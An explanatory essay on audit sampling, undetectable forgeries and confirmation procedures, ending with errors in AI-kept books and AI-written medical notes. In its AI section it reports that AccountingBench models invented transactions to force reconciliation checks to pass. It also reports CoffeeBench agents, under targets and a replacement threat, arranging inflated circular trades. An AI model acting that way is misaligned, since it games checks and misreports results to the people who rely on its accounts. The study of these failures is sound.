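| Detection probability | Invoices needed for 95% confidence | Confidence from 60 clean invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 95% |
| 80% | 74 | 91% |
| 50% | 119 | 78% |
| 10% | 598 | 26% |
| 1% | 5,990 | 3% |
| 0% | no number is enough | 0% |

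In the last row the auditor could read all 200,000 invoices and accept every one of the 10,000 false ones.

Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a region is free of a cattle disease. Early work in that field assumed a perfect test, and later work corrected for infected animals that test negative, according to a review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024).

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) applied the sample-size formula to transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of an AI agent working on a test task. They looked for flaws in the tests, such as a correct answer left where the agent could find it. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5 percent takes about 59 clean transcripts if reviewers catch every flaw and about 119 if they miss half. For a rate of 2.5 percent they give 99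 and 199, which are too low. The formula gives 119 and 239, and their figures fit a rate of 3 percent.

The detection probability is hard to measure. Mohl and colleagues assumed 80 percent for human reviewers instead of measuring it. They recommend about 100 confirmed bad items for a useful measurement, which would require screening about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten is bad.

An examiner can also be tested on planted items, but the result depends on what is planted. Mohl and colleagues created transcripts in which the agent always had access to the correct answer. When they had told the agent to reveal this access, their AI reviewers almost always noticed it. Otherwise the transcript rarely showed the access clearly, partly because agents often ignored the answer and did the task honestly. Similarly, an examiner who spots 80 percent of clumsy practice forgeries may spot none of a skilled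 forger's.

### One forger, one auditor

The formula also assumes that each false invoice gives the auditor a fresh chance to notice something wrong. This is roughly right for carelessness, since an auditor who overlooks one missing signature may well notice the next. It is wrong when one person forged all the documents with the same template and scanner, because an auditor who accepts the letterhead on one invoice will accept the identical letterhead on the next.

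A detection probability of 50 percent can therefore describe two very different situations. The auditor may notice every second false invoice, whoever made it, or may recognise everything that half of all forgers produce and nothing from the other half. With 5 percent of invoices false, these are the chances of missing all of them:

| Invoices examined | Auditor notices every second forgery | Auditor recognises only half of all forgers |
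|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22% | 52% |
| 600 | 1 in 4 million | 50% |

For the auditor in the right-hand column, 600 documents test the same thing as 60, namely whether this auditor can recognise this forger's work.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same limit in encryption software. Such software needs large prime numbers, and it checks them with a test that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four. Since each repetition divides the risk by four, 64 repetitions should reduce it to 2^−128. But a memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. If f is the probability of such an error and k the number of repetitions, the risk of accepting a non-prime is:

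4^(−k) × (1 − f) + f

The probability of a wrong result never falls below f, the probability that a memory error has corrupted the program. Gunn and colleagues estimate f at 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. After about 21 repetitions, the memory error is the larger risk, and more repetitions do not reduce it because they all use the same faulty program.

### What 600 clean documents add

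The effect on an auditor's beliefs can be worked out by counting companies. Imagine 10,000 companies, of which 2 percent have forged their records wholesale. At half of these 200 companies the forgeries are flawed, and the auditor would recognise 5 percent of the documents examined. At the other half the auditor would never recognise any. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If every document from an honest company passes, the auditor gets these results:

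| Clean documents | Honest companies left | Flawed forgeries left | Perfect forgeries left | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,800 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 60 | 9,800 | 4.6 | 100 | 1.06% |
| 600 | 9,800 | 0 | 100 | 1.01% |

Checking the first 60 documents eliminates nearly all of the flawed forgeries. Checking the next 540 lowers the chance of forgery by less than 0.05 percentage points, and checking the rest of the archive would not lower it noticeably further. Yet under the ordinary calculation, which assumes perfect detection, 600 clean documents almost certainly rule out a 5 percent rate of bad records.

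Let F be the chance of forgery before the audit and u the share of forgeries that the auditor would never recognise. However large the sample, a clean result cannot bring the chance of forgery below:

F·u / (1 − F + F·u)

When F is small, this floor is close to F·u. Examining more documents changes neither F nor u, but a different kind of test can lower u. Suppose a better test left a tenth of forgeries unrecognisable, and the auditor still had a 5 percent chance per document of recognising the rest. Finding 60 clean documents would then reduce the chance of forgery to 0.29 percent. With the original test, the auditor could not reduce it that far even by examining the whole archive.

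A clean sample can even raise the probability that the records are forged. Suppose that honest companies of this kind forget the approval signature on 1 percent of their invoices, while a perfect forger supplies every signature. Only about 24 of the 9,800 honest companies would produce a clean sample of 600 invoices, but all 100 perfect forgers would, so the chance of forgery after such a result is 81 percent.

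Gunn and colleagues describe this effect for police line-ups. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased so that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. The audit figure of 81 percent depends on every honest company making mistakes at the same rate. If even a few in every hundred honest companies make no mistakes, most of the effect disappears. A forger who knows about the effect can also leave some signatures out. Still, an auditor who finds no mistakes in a large sample from a disorderly office has a reason to ask how the documents were prepared.

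### The footnote in the sampling standard

The risk that an auditor fails to recognise a forged document is a nonsampling risk, which statistical sampling does not reduce. According to the PCAOB, evaluating a sample concerns only whether the bad items are proportionately represented in it, not how the auditor treats them.

In a footnote to the appendix of its sampling standard, the PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, so its planning model, AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, has no term for it.

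The missing term is easy to add. Let m be the chance that the auditor would not recognise the misstatement in any number of documents. The test then fails either because the sample misses the misstatement, with probability TD, or because the sample includes it and the auditor does not recognise it:

AR = IR × CR × AP × (TD + (1 − TD) × m)

In the PCAOB's example, the first three terms multiply to 15 percent and TD is 33 percent, which gives the intended overall risk of 5 percent if m is zero. If m is 50 percent, the overall risk is 10 percent. Examining every item would reduce TD to zero but leave an overall risk of 7.5 percent, so no sample size would meet the 5 percent target.

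The footnote's assumption is more reasonable for honest mistakes than for forgery. A supervisor who repeats part of the work will often find a signature that a junior colleague overlooked. But if the supervisor looks at the same forged letter with only the knowledge the colleague had, the review adds little.

### When forgers slip

Someone who invents thousands of documents will probably make mistakes, such as a total that does not add up or an account number that differs from last month's. If these mistakes are scattered independently among the forgeries and the auditor can recognise them, a larger sample does help. When every document is forged and one in twenty contains a mistake, a sample of 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 percent of the documents are forged, the auditor needs 1,197 for the same chance.

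An auditor who compares documents with each other gains even more from a larger sample. Sixty documents form 1,770 possible pairs and 600 form 179,700, so a sample ten times as large gives about a hundred times as many chances to find a duplicate or a contradiction. The repeated loans at Equity Funding could be found this way.

AI forgeries can contain mistakes too. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, write the text of receipts and an image model turn it into realistic photographs. Many of the 935 fakes had subtotals that did not match the items or tax that did not match the rate shown, because the image model drew digits without doing the calculations. Thirty people judged these fakes alongside 300 genuine receipts. They were good at spotting visual differences, but worse at identifying the fakes than the best AI models, which checked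 the sums.

A forger can avoid such errors by altering a genuine document and leaving its amounts alone. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI agents to alter 47 real bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents in this way. The agents replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. They made the replacements inconsistently, and the researchers knowingly left the contradictions in.

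Three people with experience in checking loan applications each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing that anything had been altered. Of their 132 judgements, 14 cited a problem that the forgery had caused:

| Contradictions in the identifying numbers | Files judged | Judgements citing real evidence of the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 |
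| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 concerned mismatched numbers. The reviewers also complained about how some statements looked, but the shaded bands they objected to were in the originals.

These results partly support the argument that forgers make mistakes, since one well-founded concern can be enough to start an investigation, and reviewers had many chances to find one in each applicant's files. But most of the contradictions were between files, and the reviewers rarely noticed those. A larger sample would have contained more of these contradictions, but it would not have made anyone compare the files.

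The study is too small to give a general detection rate, and it included no genuine files. The reviewers earned only $25 or $30 each, and the researchers work for a company that sells fraud detection. Most of the files without contradictions were credit-card statements, so the type of document may have affected that result. Ren and colleagues point out that replacing each number with the same substitute throughout would have removed every clue behind the 14 correct concerns. They did not test files made this way, and reviewers might have found other clues in them.

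Forgers can achieve that consistency by using software to generate every document from one invented ledger, so that the totals, dates and account numbers agree. They can also run the auditor's likely checks before handing anything over, and correct whatever fails. At Parmalat and Wirecard the crucial forgeries were a few letters and statements about enormous balances, so the forgers had few documents to get right.

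Telling auditors to be more suspicious is not enough either. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people wrongly called genuine receipts and lists synthetic 51.3 percent of the time, often because of creases, warping or uneven alignment that are normal in printed receipts. At that rate, an auditor would wrongly flag about 31 of 60 genuine receipts. The formula for detection probability assumes that someone follows up each flag and clears the genuine documents, which would be expensive with so many false alarms.

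High false-alarm rates also make detection rates hard to interpret. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study in which people correctly identified documents forged with a newer OpenAI image model 50.1 percent of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for each document would also flag about half of the forgeries, so this rate alone does not show that people could tell forged documents from genuine ones.

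Practitioners who are fooled by an AI-generated receipt take it for a real one, so they cannot know from experience that none has fooled them. Some remain confident nonetheless, including one who told ICAEW in 2025 that they had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool them.

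## Checking sampled items with someone outside

If 5 percent of a company's invoices are false, an auditor who reads only the company's own papers and recognises one false invoice in ten must check 598 invoices to be 95 percent confident of catching at least one that is false. If asking the supplier exposes nine false invoices in ten, 66 are enough. Both detection rates are invented to illustrate the value of an outside check. At ten minutes each, the 598 invoices would take about 100 hours, so the auditor could spend an hour and a half on each of the 66 enquiries in the same total time.

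The higher rate depends on reaching someone the company does not control, which is harder than it sounds.

### Which evidence deserves more trust

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, contains four general comparisons. The reasons for them mostly come down to how many people or systems a forger would have to control:

| More reliable | Less reliable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company | Evidence only from inside the company | The forger needs an accomplice outside, or has to impersonate one |
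| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence that reaches the auditor through others | Nobody in between can alter it |
| Original documents | Photocopies, faxes and scans | A copy hides erasures and pasted signatures |
| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | One person cannot change it alone |

The best evidence for a bank balance is the bank's own reply to the auditor, or the balance the auditor sees directly on the bank's website. An original statement that the bank sent to the company comes next, then a scan of that statement, then the company's ledger. A manager's word comes last, and the PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence on their own.

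A document's source and its form can conflict as signs of its reliability. At Parmalat, the forgery was a signed letter on the bank's letterhead, and the bank's true answer arrived by fax. The source mattered more than the form, so the auditor has to verify who sent a document rather than rely on its letterhead.

The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must investigate when something suggests that a document is false. It warns that gathering more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. By that reasoning, enlarging a sample of forged records would not make it more reliable.

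### McKesson & Robbins

In the 1930s, American auditors could approve a company's accounts without seeing its goods or writing to its customers. The fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins ended that practice. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica, and he and his brothers had faked a trade in crude drugs. On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold the drugs to McKesson and stored them until it found a buyer, while Manning & Company handled the money. Fictitious inventories and receivables made up more than 20 percent of McKesson's reported assets at the end of 1937, according to Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*.

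Besides the ledger, the auditors saw board minutes authorising the use of Manning & Company, and monthly statements from it that now appear to have been forged. They also testified that the five suppliers had mailed confirmations of the stock directly to the auditors' offices. Direct mailing, which today's rules require, did not help because the suppliers were either fictitious or fronts for Coster. A visit to the supposed warehouses would have been more likely to expose the fraud.

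The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938 and eventually issued a 501-page report (SEC, 1940). The accountants' American institute moved faster, approving *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939) in September 1939. *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* made it normal practice for auditors to attend stock counts and to confirm receivables with customers, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. Coster would have had more to fear from the stock counts, since he could have answered letters to his customers as easily as letters to his suppliers.

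### The American rule on confirmation

The current rule is the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which the PCAOB adopted on 28 September 2023 and the SEC approved on 1 December. It applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The auditor must check the cash that third parties hold for the company and the money that its customers owe, either by asking a knowledgeable outsider for confirmation or by directly accessing information that the outsider maintains. The cash requirement is new, while the one for receivables carries over from the old standard, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2023).

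If experience suggests that neither method is feasible for receivables, the auditor may instead examine papers the company received from outsiders, such as purchase orders or carriers' shipping documents, and must record the reason. This exception does not apply to cash. If cash or receivables carry a significant risk and the auditor used neither method, the auditor must tell the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. The international standards leave more to judgement. Under ISA 330, the auditor must consider whether to seek confirmations but need not send any.

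### Choosing the address

The auditor selects the items, decides who would know the answer, and makes sure each request is correctly addressed. AS 2310 does not prescribe how to check the address. The safest way is to look it up in a source the company can't influence, such as the bank's website or a public register, rather than use the one on the company's documents.

Russell Wasendorf exploited auditors who relied on the bank address he gave them. He ran Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, and stole more than $200 million from his customers over nearly twenty years. In a confession he left in July 2012, he said he had rented a post office box in the bank's name and put its address on forged bank statements. When auditors and regulators sent confirmation forms there, he typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the forms back.

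The National Futures Association, which supervised the firm, then switched to an electronic service that sent its requests straight to the bank instead of to Wasendorf's post office box, so he could no longer answer them with forgeries. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July 2012, as the new check was about to reach his account. The next day the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged in a court complaint that Peregrine had claimed more than $220 million of customer money while holding about $5 million. A court later sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

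### Sending the request and reading the reply

The PCAOB requires the auditor to send each request directly to the outside party and to receive the answer directly. Even the company's internal auditors may not do either on the auditor's behalf. If the outside party sends its answer to the company instead, the auditor asks the party to resend it directly. If no answer then arrives, the auditor treats the request as unanswered.

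The wording of the request also affects how reliable the answer is. If the form states the balance and asks the customer to agree, the customer might sign without looking it up. A blank form, on which the customer has to fill in the amount, may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people return it. A *negative* request asks for an answer only if the customer disagrees. A customer who does not exist will never answer, so a forged balance would appear to be confirmed. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

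An electronic service such as the one that caught Wasendorf adds another party that could fail. The auditor has to understand the service's safeguards against interception, determine whether they work, and find out whether the company could override them, for instance because it owns a stake in the service. If the company could override them, the auditor is not allowed to use the service.

When the reply arrives, the auditor checks who sent it. The PCAOB's examples of warning signs include an address different from the one on the request, no signature or other identification, and no copy of the original request or email chain. The auditor can also telephone the outside party, but should place the call and use a number obtained independently. A familiar voice on an incoming call is now weak evidence. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports charges against three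 men over an alleged scheme that used AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers. A call can help verify a written reply but cannot replace it, because an oral answer alone does not count as a reply.

A genuine reply may still disagree with the books. If the customer reports owing €30,000 and the ledger shows €40,000, the company may have overstated the debt, or a payment of €10,000 may have been in the post at year end. The auditor has to find out which, generally from outside evidence, and consider whether the difference reveals a weakness in the company's controls.

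### Emails from belgacomics.com

The three warning signs do not help when the auditor has written to the forger, as appears to have happened in a case that became public in 2025.

A group of lenders, including BlackRock's HPS Investment Partners, lent money to telecom companies controlled by Bankim Brahmbhatt. The loans were secured by money that the companies' customers supposedly owed them. In August 2025, the lenders' agent sued in New York for more than $500 million, alleging that "many, if not all" of these receivables did not exist (Nicholson, *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*). Brahmbhatt disputes the allegations, according to The Daily Hodl (2025).

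IBTimes UK reports that HPS, one of the lenders, engaged Deloitte to make random checks with customers and later appointed the accounting firm CBIZ to audit the assets every year. In July 2025, an HPS employee noticed something odd about the customers' email addresses. According to court documents reported by Republic World (2025), Brahmbhatt's companies had supplied the customer emails meant to prove the invoice amounts, and many of the addresses did not match the customers' public domains. For example, messages in the name of the Belgian telecom company BICS came from belgacomics.com, but BICS uses bics.com.

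The original complaint described false emails confirming more than $26 million. By November 2026 the companies themselves, now in bankruptcy and suing Brahmbhatt, alleged 26 fabricated confirmations in the names of 18 telecom companies, covering about $158 million, according to Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets*. On 2 November the Gujarat High Court froze the assets of Brahmbhatt and his associates. It found that the companies had an arguable case, which is far short of a finding of fraud.

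If the allegations are true, anyone who sent a question to belgacomics.com would have received a reply from the expected address, possibly with a signature and the whole email chain. Drawing more invoices at random would have produced more such replies. Comparing 18 domains with the customers' websites, however, would take perhaps an hour. The case does not establish that Deloitte or CBIZ broke any rule, because lenders can commission checks much narrower than an audit, and AS 2310 does not apply to those checks.

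The lenders also allege that they received more fabricated emails after confronting the borrower. Someone who doubts a confirmation therefore gains little by asking the company for a better one.

Lenders still report this kind of trouble. In October 2026, a fund run by the investment bank Jefferies alleged that an iron ore trader and another company had falsified documents for at least 50 receivables, according to The Business Times' *Jefferies-run fund alleges ‘industrial-scale’ fraud* (2026).

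### False answers from real banks

Writing to the correct address does not help if the person who replies is part of the fraud. The standard example is Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York. Its auditor, Deloitte's Chinese firm, described the case in its resignation letter of 22 May 2011.

Deloitte already held bank confirmations for the year to March 2011, but decided to visit some of the banks again. Bank staff told the auditors that earlier replies were false, that the banks had no record of some transactions, and that Longtop had large loans which those replies had left out. Deloitte began a second round of confirmations on 17 May. Within hours Longtop's officials stopped it by telling banks that Deloitte was not the company's auditor and seizing confirmation papers on bank premises. According to Deloitte, Longtop's chairman admitted three days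 later that there was fake cash on the books because of fake revenue in the past.

Deloitte did not say who had produced the false replies. Employees at bank branches may have colluded with Longtop, as commentators suspected at the time, or someone may have intercepted the requests. An auditor cannot always tell which of these happened, and a dishonest clerk at a real bank will pass every check of address and identity.

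The best remedy is to ask another part of the bank that the clerk does not control, such as its head office. KPMG wanted this at Wirecard and would not accept a branch employee's word. The extra check takes time, so auditors tend to reserve it for the largest balances or for replies they have reason to doubt. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider what they know about an outside party's motives when choosing whom to ask. A trustee whom the company picked and paid is a poor choice if the bank itself can answer.

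### Counting goods and following payments

An auditor can check some items without relying on anyone's word. For goods in a warehouse, the auditor picks items from the stock list and looks for them on the shelves, and also picks items from the shelves and looks for them on the list.

A count proves little about any other day. The PCAOB cautions that observation is limited to the moment it takes place, and that people may behave differently when watched. A company with two warehouses could truck goods from one to the other overnight and have them counted twice, so the auditor should have both warehouses counted on the same day. A count also doesn't establish who owns the goods, or that a sealed drum's contents match its label.

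The auditor can check money that customers owe by waiting to see whether they pay. Suppose the books show an unpaid invoice for €40,000 on 31 December. The auditor gets the January statement from the bank, looks for a payment from that customer, and compares it with the invoice. If only €30,000 arrived, the auditor asks about the rest.

Payments are harder to fake than letters because someone has to send the money. But a company can send €5 million to an accomplice, who pays it back as a "customer", and then reuse the same money to settle ten false invoices in turn. The auditor therefore has to check which account each payment came from and look for similar sums leaving the company shortly before.

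Nicholson reports that Brahmbhatt's lenders accuse his companies of paying the interest on old loans with money from new ones. Such payments are real, but they don't show that the borrower has paying customers. Tracing payments also means waiting for them, and the payment on an invoice due in June would come too late to support an audit report signed in March.

### PDFs that came through the company

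Most of the outside documents in an audit reach the auditor from the company's own computers. A supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, the company stores it, and months later an employee sends the auditor a copy. The company could have changed the amount on the invoice before sending the copy.

American standards had no specific rule for such documents until recently, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). This gap mattered more as auditors began to run software over every transaction in an account. The new paragraph .10A of AS 1105 applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for calendar-year companies it first applies to their 2026 accounts.

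The auditor first has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor then tests either the information itself, for changes the company made, or the controls that are supposed to prevent such changes. To test the information, the auditor could draw 59 of the PDF invoices at random and ask the suppliers for their own copies. If all 59 match, and the copies really came from the suppliers, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the invoices were altered.

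Testing the controls is cheaper but protects less against the people in charge of them. At Parmalat, for example, the finance chief was one of the forgers. Neither test, taken literally, catches an unaltered invoice from a supplier that someone at the company invented.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) then softened the duty. The regulator will not object if the auditor does no separate testing after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor bases this conclusion on the assessed risk, how important the information is to the audit, and what other procedures have shown, including the enquiry into how the company handles its files. In one example from the regulator's staff guidance, *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*,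 suppliers email PDF invoices and the company uploads them to its archive without processing them.

This is sensible for thousands of small bills from well-known suppliers, where separate tests would cost more than they are worth. It is harder to justify for large or unusual items, because the auditor learns how the files are handled partly from the people who handle them, and a skilled forger will also make forgery seem unlikely.

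### Customers who do not answer

If a customer does not reply, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence. For receivables, the PCAOB suggests checking later payments, shipping documents, or papers such as purchase orders and signed contracts. The auditor also has to reconsider the risk of fraud.

The choice among these fallback tests matters because invented customers may be the ones who don't reply. Suppose the auditor writes to 60 customers, and 45 confirm their balances while 15 do not answer. If false customers never answer, every false item in the sample is among those 15, and only the fallback test can detect it. With 5 percent of receivables false, a fallback that detects one false item in ten gives the whole check a confidence of only 26 percent, and reading the company's own shipping papers could easily be that weak. If tracing payments through the bank detects nine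 in ten, the confidence is 94 percent.

When no other evidence settles the matter, the auditor treats the item as wholly misstated, like an invoice that the company cannot produce.

Many events leave no outside trace. A supplier knows what it charged, but not whether a manager approved the invoice before the company paid it. Much of what an AI agent does in its own workspace may also leave no outside record, though its emails and payments do. For such items, the auditor has to rely on the record-keeper's papers and the controls over them.

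It is then better to report the two kinds of item separately. If 40 sampled items had an outside trace and all checked out, the rate of bad items among records of that kind is below 7.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, provided the outsiders were honest and careful. If the other 20 had only internal papers and all looked clean, the limit for records of that kind is 13.9 percent, and it holds only if the auditor would have recognised every false paper.

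## What goes wrong in accounts and notes that AI systems write

When an AI system keeps a company's books or writes a clinic's notes, it is the record-keeper the auditor has to check. Tests since 2025 have found errors in single entries, which a random sample would catch, and errors that no sample of entries would expose.

### Wrong and invented entries

In July 2025, the start-up Penrose ran an early test, AccountingBench, in which AI models had to close a year of a real software company's books, month by month. After the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1 percent of those calculated by human accountants, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later the errors compounded, and balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

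The models also had to pass reconciliation checks, which compare totals that should agree. Some reports claim that models forced these checks to pass, and Penrose's write-up supports them. Penrose wrote that a model could get past the check by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones, and that the models did so although their instructions explicitly forbade it. This account comes from passages that readers quoted in an online discussion copied on frontpage, and those passages do not give a frequency.

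Sampling entries would work better here than the reconciliation, because an invented transaction has no invoice to support it. If 15 percent of the recorded dollars were false, a random sample of 19 dollars would include at least one false dollar 95 percent of the time. But an auditor who tested only the first month would have found the books fairly accurate.

Newer models do much better. Mercor (2026), which sells expert-made data to AI developers, released the benchmark APEX-Accounting with the finance-software company Ramp on 31 July 2026. Each task is part of a month-end close at a simulated company, and the AI agent has to find the relevant files itself. An AI judge marks the answer against a list of criteria, and its marks match those of expert graders 97 percent of the time.

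Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Claude Fable 5 led at launch, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4, with margins of error of nearly 5 points. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, which shrank from 160 tasks to 100.

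Complete solutions are much rarer. In July, no model solved more than 2.6 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts, and 58 percent of the tasks were never solved by any model. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still found that the best models fully completed only a small share of tasks on the first try. A model that closes one month's books correctly has therefore given only weak evidence that it will do the same the next month.

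If entries in a ledger failed as often as the best model fails Mercor's criteria, an auditor would need to check nine random entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. Mercor's tasks are deliberately difficult, so routine entries probably fail less often.

About seven in ten failures of the three leading models in July were reasoning failures. A model might notice a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry. If the correction needed its own entry and the model never made one, a sample from the ledger cannot include it. To find the missing entry, the auditor has to start from the source documents, as in a search for unrecorded invoices.

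### Correct entries with a wrong total

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' summaries follow from their own entries. Each of the 710 test cases contains an invented company's invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and state the final balance sheet. In 230 cases the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction instead.

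For the other 480 cases, the researchers compared the model's stated balance sheet with the correct one. They also had software add the model's entries to the opening balances and checked that result the same way. DeepSeek Chat stated a correct balance sheet in 6.7 percent of cases, but its entries produced a correct one in 47.3 percent. The gap was 31 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 29 for Qwen 3 and 26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best of the six models stated a correct balance sheet in 46 percent of cases. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, and the gap may be smaller now.

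An auditor could check every one of those correct entries against its documents and still miss the error in the total. Adding up the entries would reveal it, and software can do this for the whole ledger in seconds, so there is no reason to sample. But this is only a first step, because DeepSeek Chat's entries themselves gave the wrong balance sheet in more than half of the cases.

Tumpati and colleagues also used software to show models where their stated totals differed from their entries. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but the share of contradictions that the smaller models identified correctly fell by 13 to 52 points. A company that makes its AI bookkeeper reconcile totals may therefore get books whose totals match the entries but that don't show a conflict between the documents.

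Entries can also cite the wrong documents. In a smaller set of cases, 52 percent of the entries with the right account and amount did so, and stricter instructions lowered this share by only 1.4 points. An auditor who follows such a citation finds a document that does not support the entry. This is a deviation if company rules require a correct citation, but the auditor still has to find the right document before deciding whether the amount is wrong. At that error rate, an auditor who sampled 60 entries with the right account and amount would have to search for the right document about 31 times.

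### Circular trades with genuine documents

In a *circular trade*, two firms sell goods to each other so that both can record revenue. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) observed AI agents arranging such trades in a simulated coffee market. The researchers work at Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and KPMG's Japanese audit firm.

Six agents ran two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers. In the main 90-day runs, their only goal was to maximise net income, and no tested model traded with the rival roaster or messaged it. For a separate 30-day test, the researchers gave both roasters a target that no model had reached when it had no target, and warned them that they would be replaced if they missed it. The instructions let each agent choose its method.

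GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed circular trades at inflated prices. Whether they took place depended on the target, the accounting rules and the model running the other roaster. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, with at least one such trade:

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, stock kept at purchase price | Net-income target, stock revalued at the end |
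|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one run with a revenue target of $20,000, two Astra agents sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue. Under a net-income target, two Astra agents sold each other one kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each agent recorded a profit of nearly $12,000, and the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books at $12,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal.

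A monetary-unit sample would almost certainly have included these sales because they were so large, but they would have passed a document check. The offer, acceptance, delivery and invoice were all real, and the rival firm would have confirmed the balance. Tracing payments would not have helped before the end of the run either, because the firms gave each other 90 days to pay.

To catch such a trade, the auditor has to ask whether it makes commercial sense. Here, comparing its price with the market's would have been enough. The auditor can also search the full list of transactions for firms that are both customer and supplier, and check what they sold each other. The clearest evidence was in the agents' messages, where Astra openly proposed the swap as a way to record revenue.

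The revaluation in the last column wrote stock down to recent market prices, ignoring trades between firms that had sold to each other. This made most circular trades pointless, but two Astra agents then stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. A single sentence in the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, was more effective. It eliminated the inflated trades, and the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost.

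### Medical notes compared with transcripts

An *AI scribe* listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the clinician signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 565 notes from three commercial scribes with full transcripts of the 142 consultations behind them. Most of the notes date from August 2026. The consultations were recorded role-plays, simulated encounters or scripts the researchers had written, so none involved real patients.

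AI models searched the notes for errors. Two other AI reviewers tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers upheld 618 findings. A clinician among the researchers agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. At least one confirmed failure appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes. The figure was 24.8 percent excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented.

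Some of the failures could harm a patient. One note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a heart attack.

At a failure rate of 31.3 percent, a sample of eight notes from different consultations would include at least one failed note 95 percent of the time. But the rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so a scribe vendor's error rate means little without its definition of failure. Fox and colleagues used the same AI model to review the candidate findings from 115 of the notes twice. When the model was told to reject any finding it could defensibly refute, 28 percent of the notes failed, compared with 97 percent when it was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer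 would want corrected.

Britain's medicines regulator does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises consultations for a clinician to review, and it relies on that review to catch errors. A missing signature shows that a clinician skipped a step, but a signed note may still be wrong. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the failures a signing clinician would have noticed.

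### When the recording no longer exists

If a clinic deletes the audio and the transcript, a reviewer can compare the note only with whatever other records exist. These are the six largest groups of findings and the evidence that could still expose them:

| Failure | Findings | Remaining evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | Prescriptions and earlier records, in some cases |
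| Invented name or sex | 93 | The patient's registration |
| Diagnosis given to the patient but missing from the note | 53 | Only someone's memory |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into a calendar date | 44 | The appointment date, if the result is impossible |
| History taken remotely but recorded as a physical examination | 42 | An appointment list that shows a telephone call |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | Test results and bookings |

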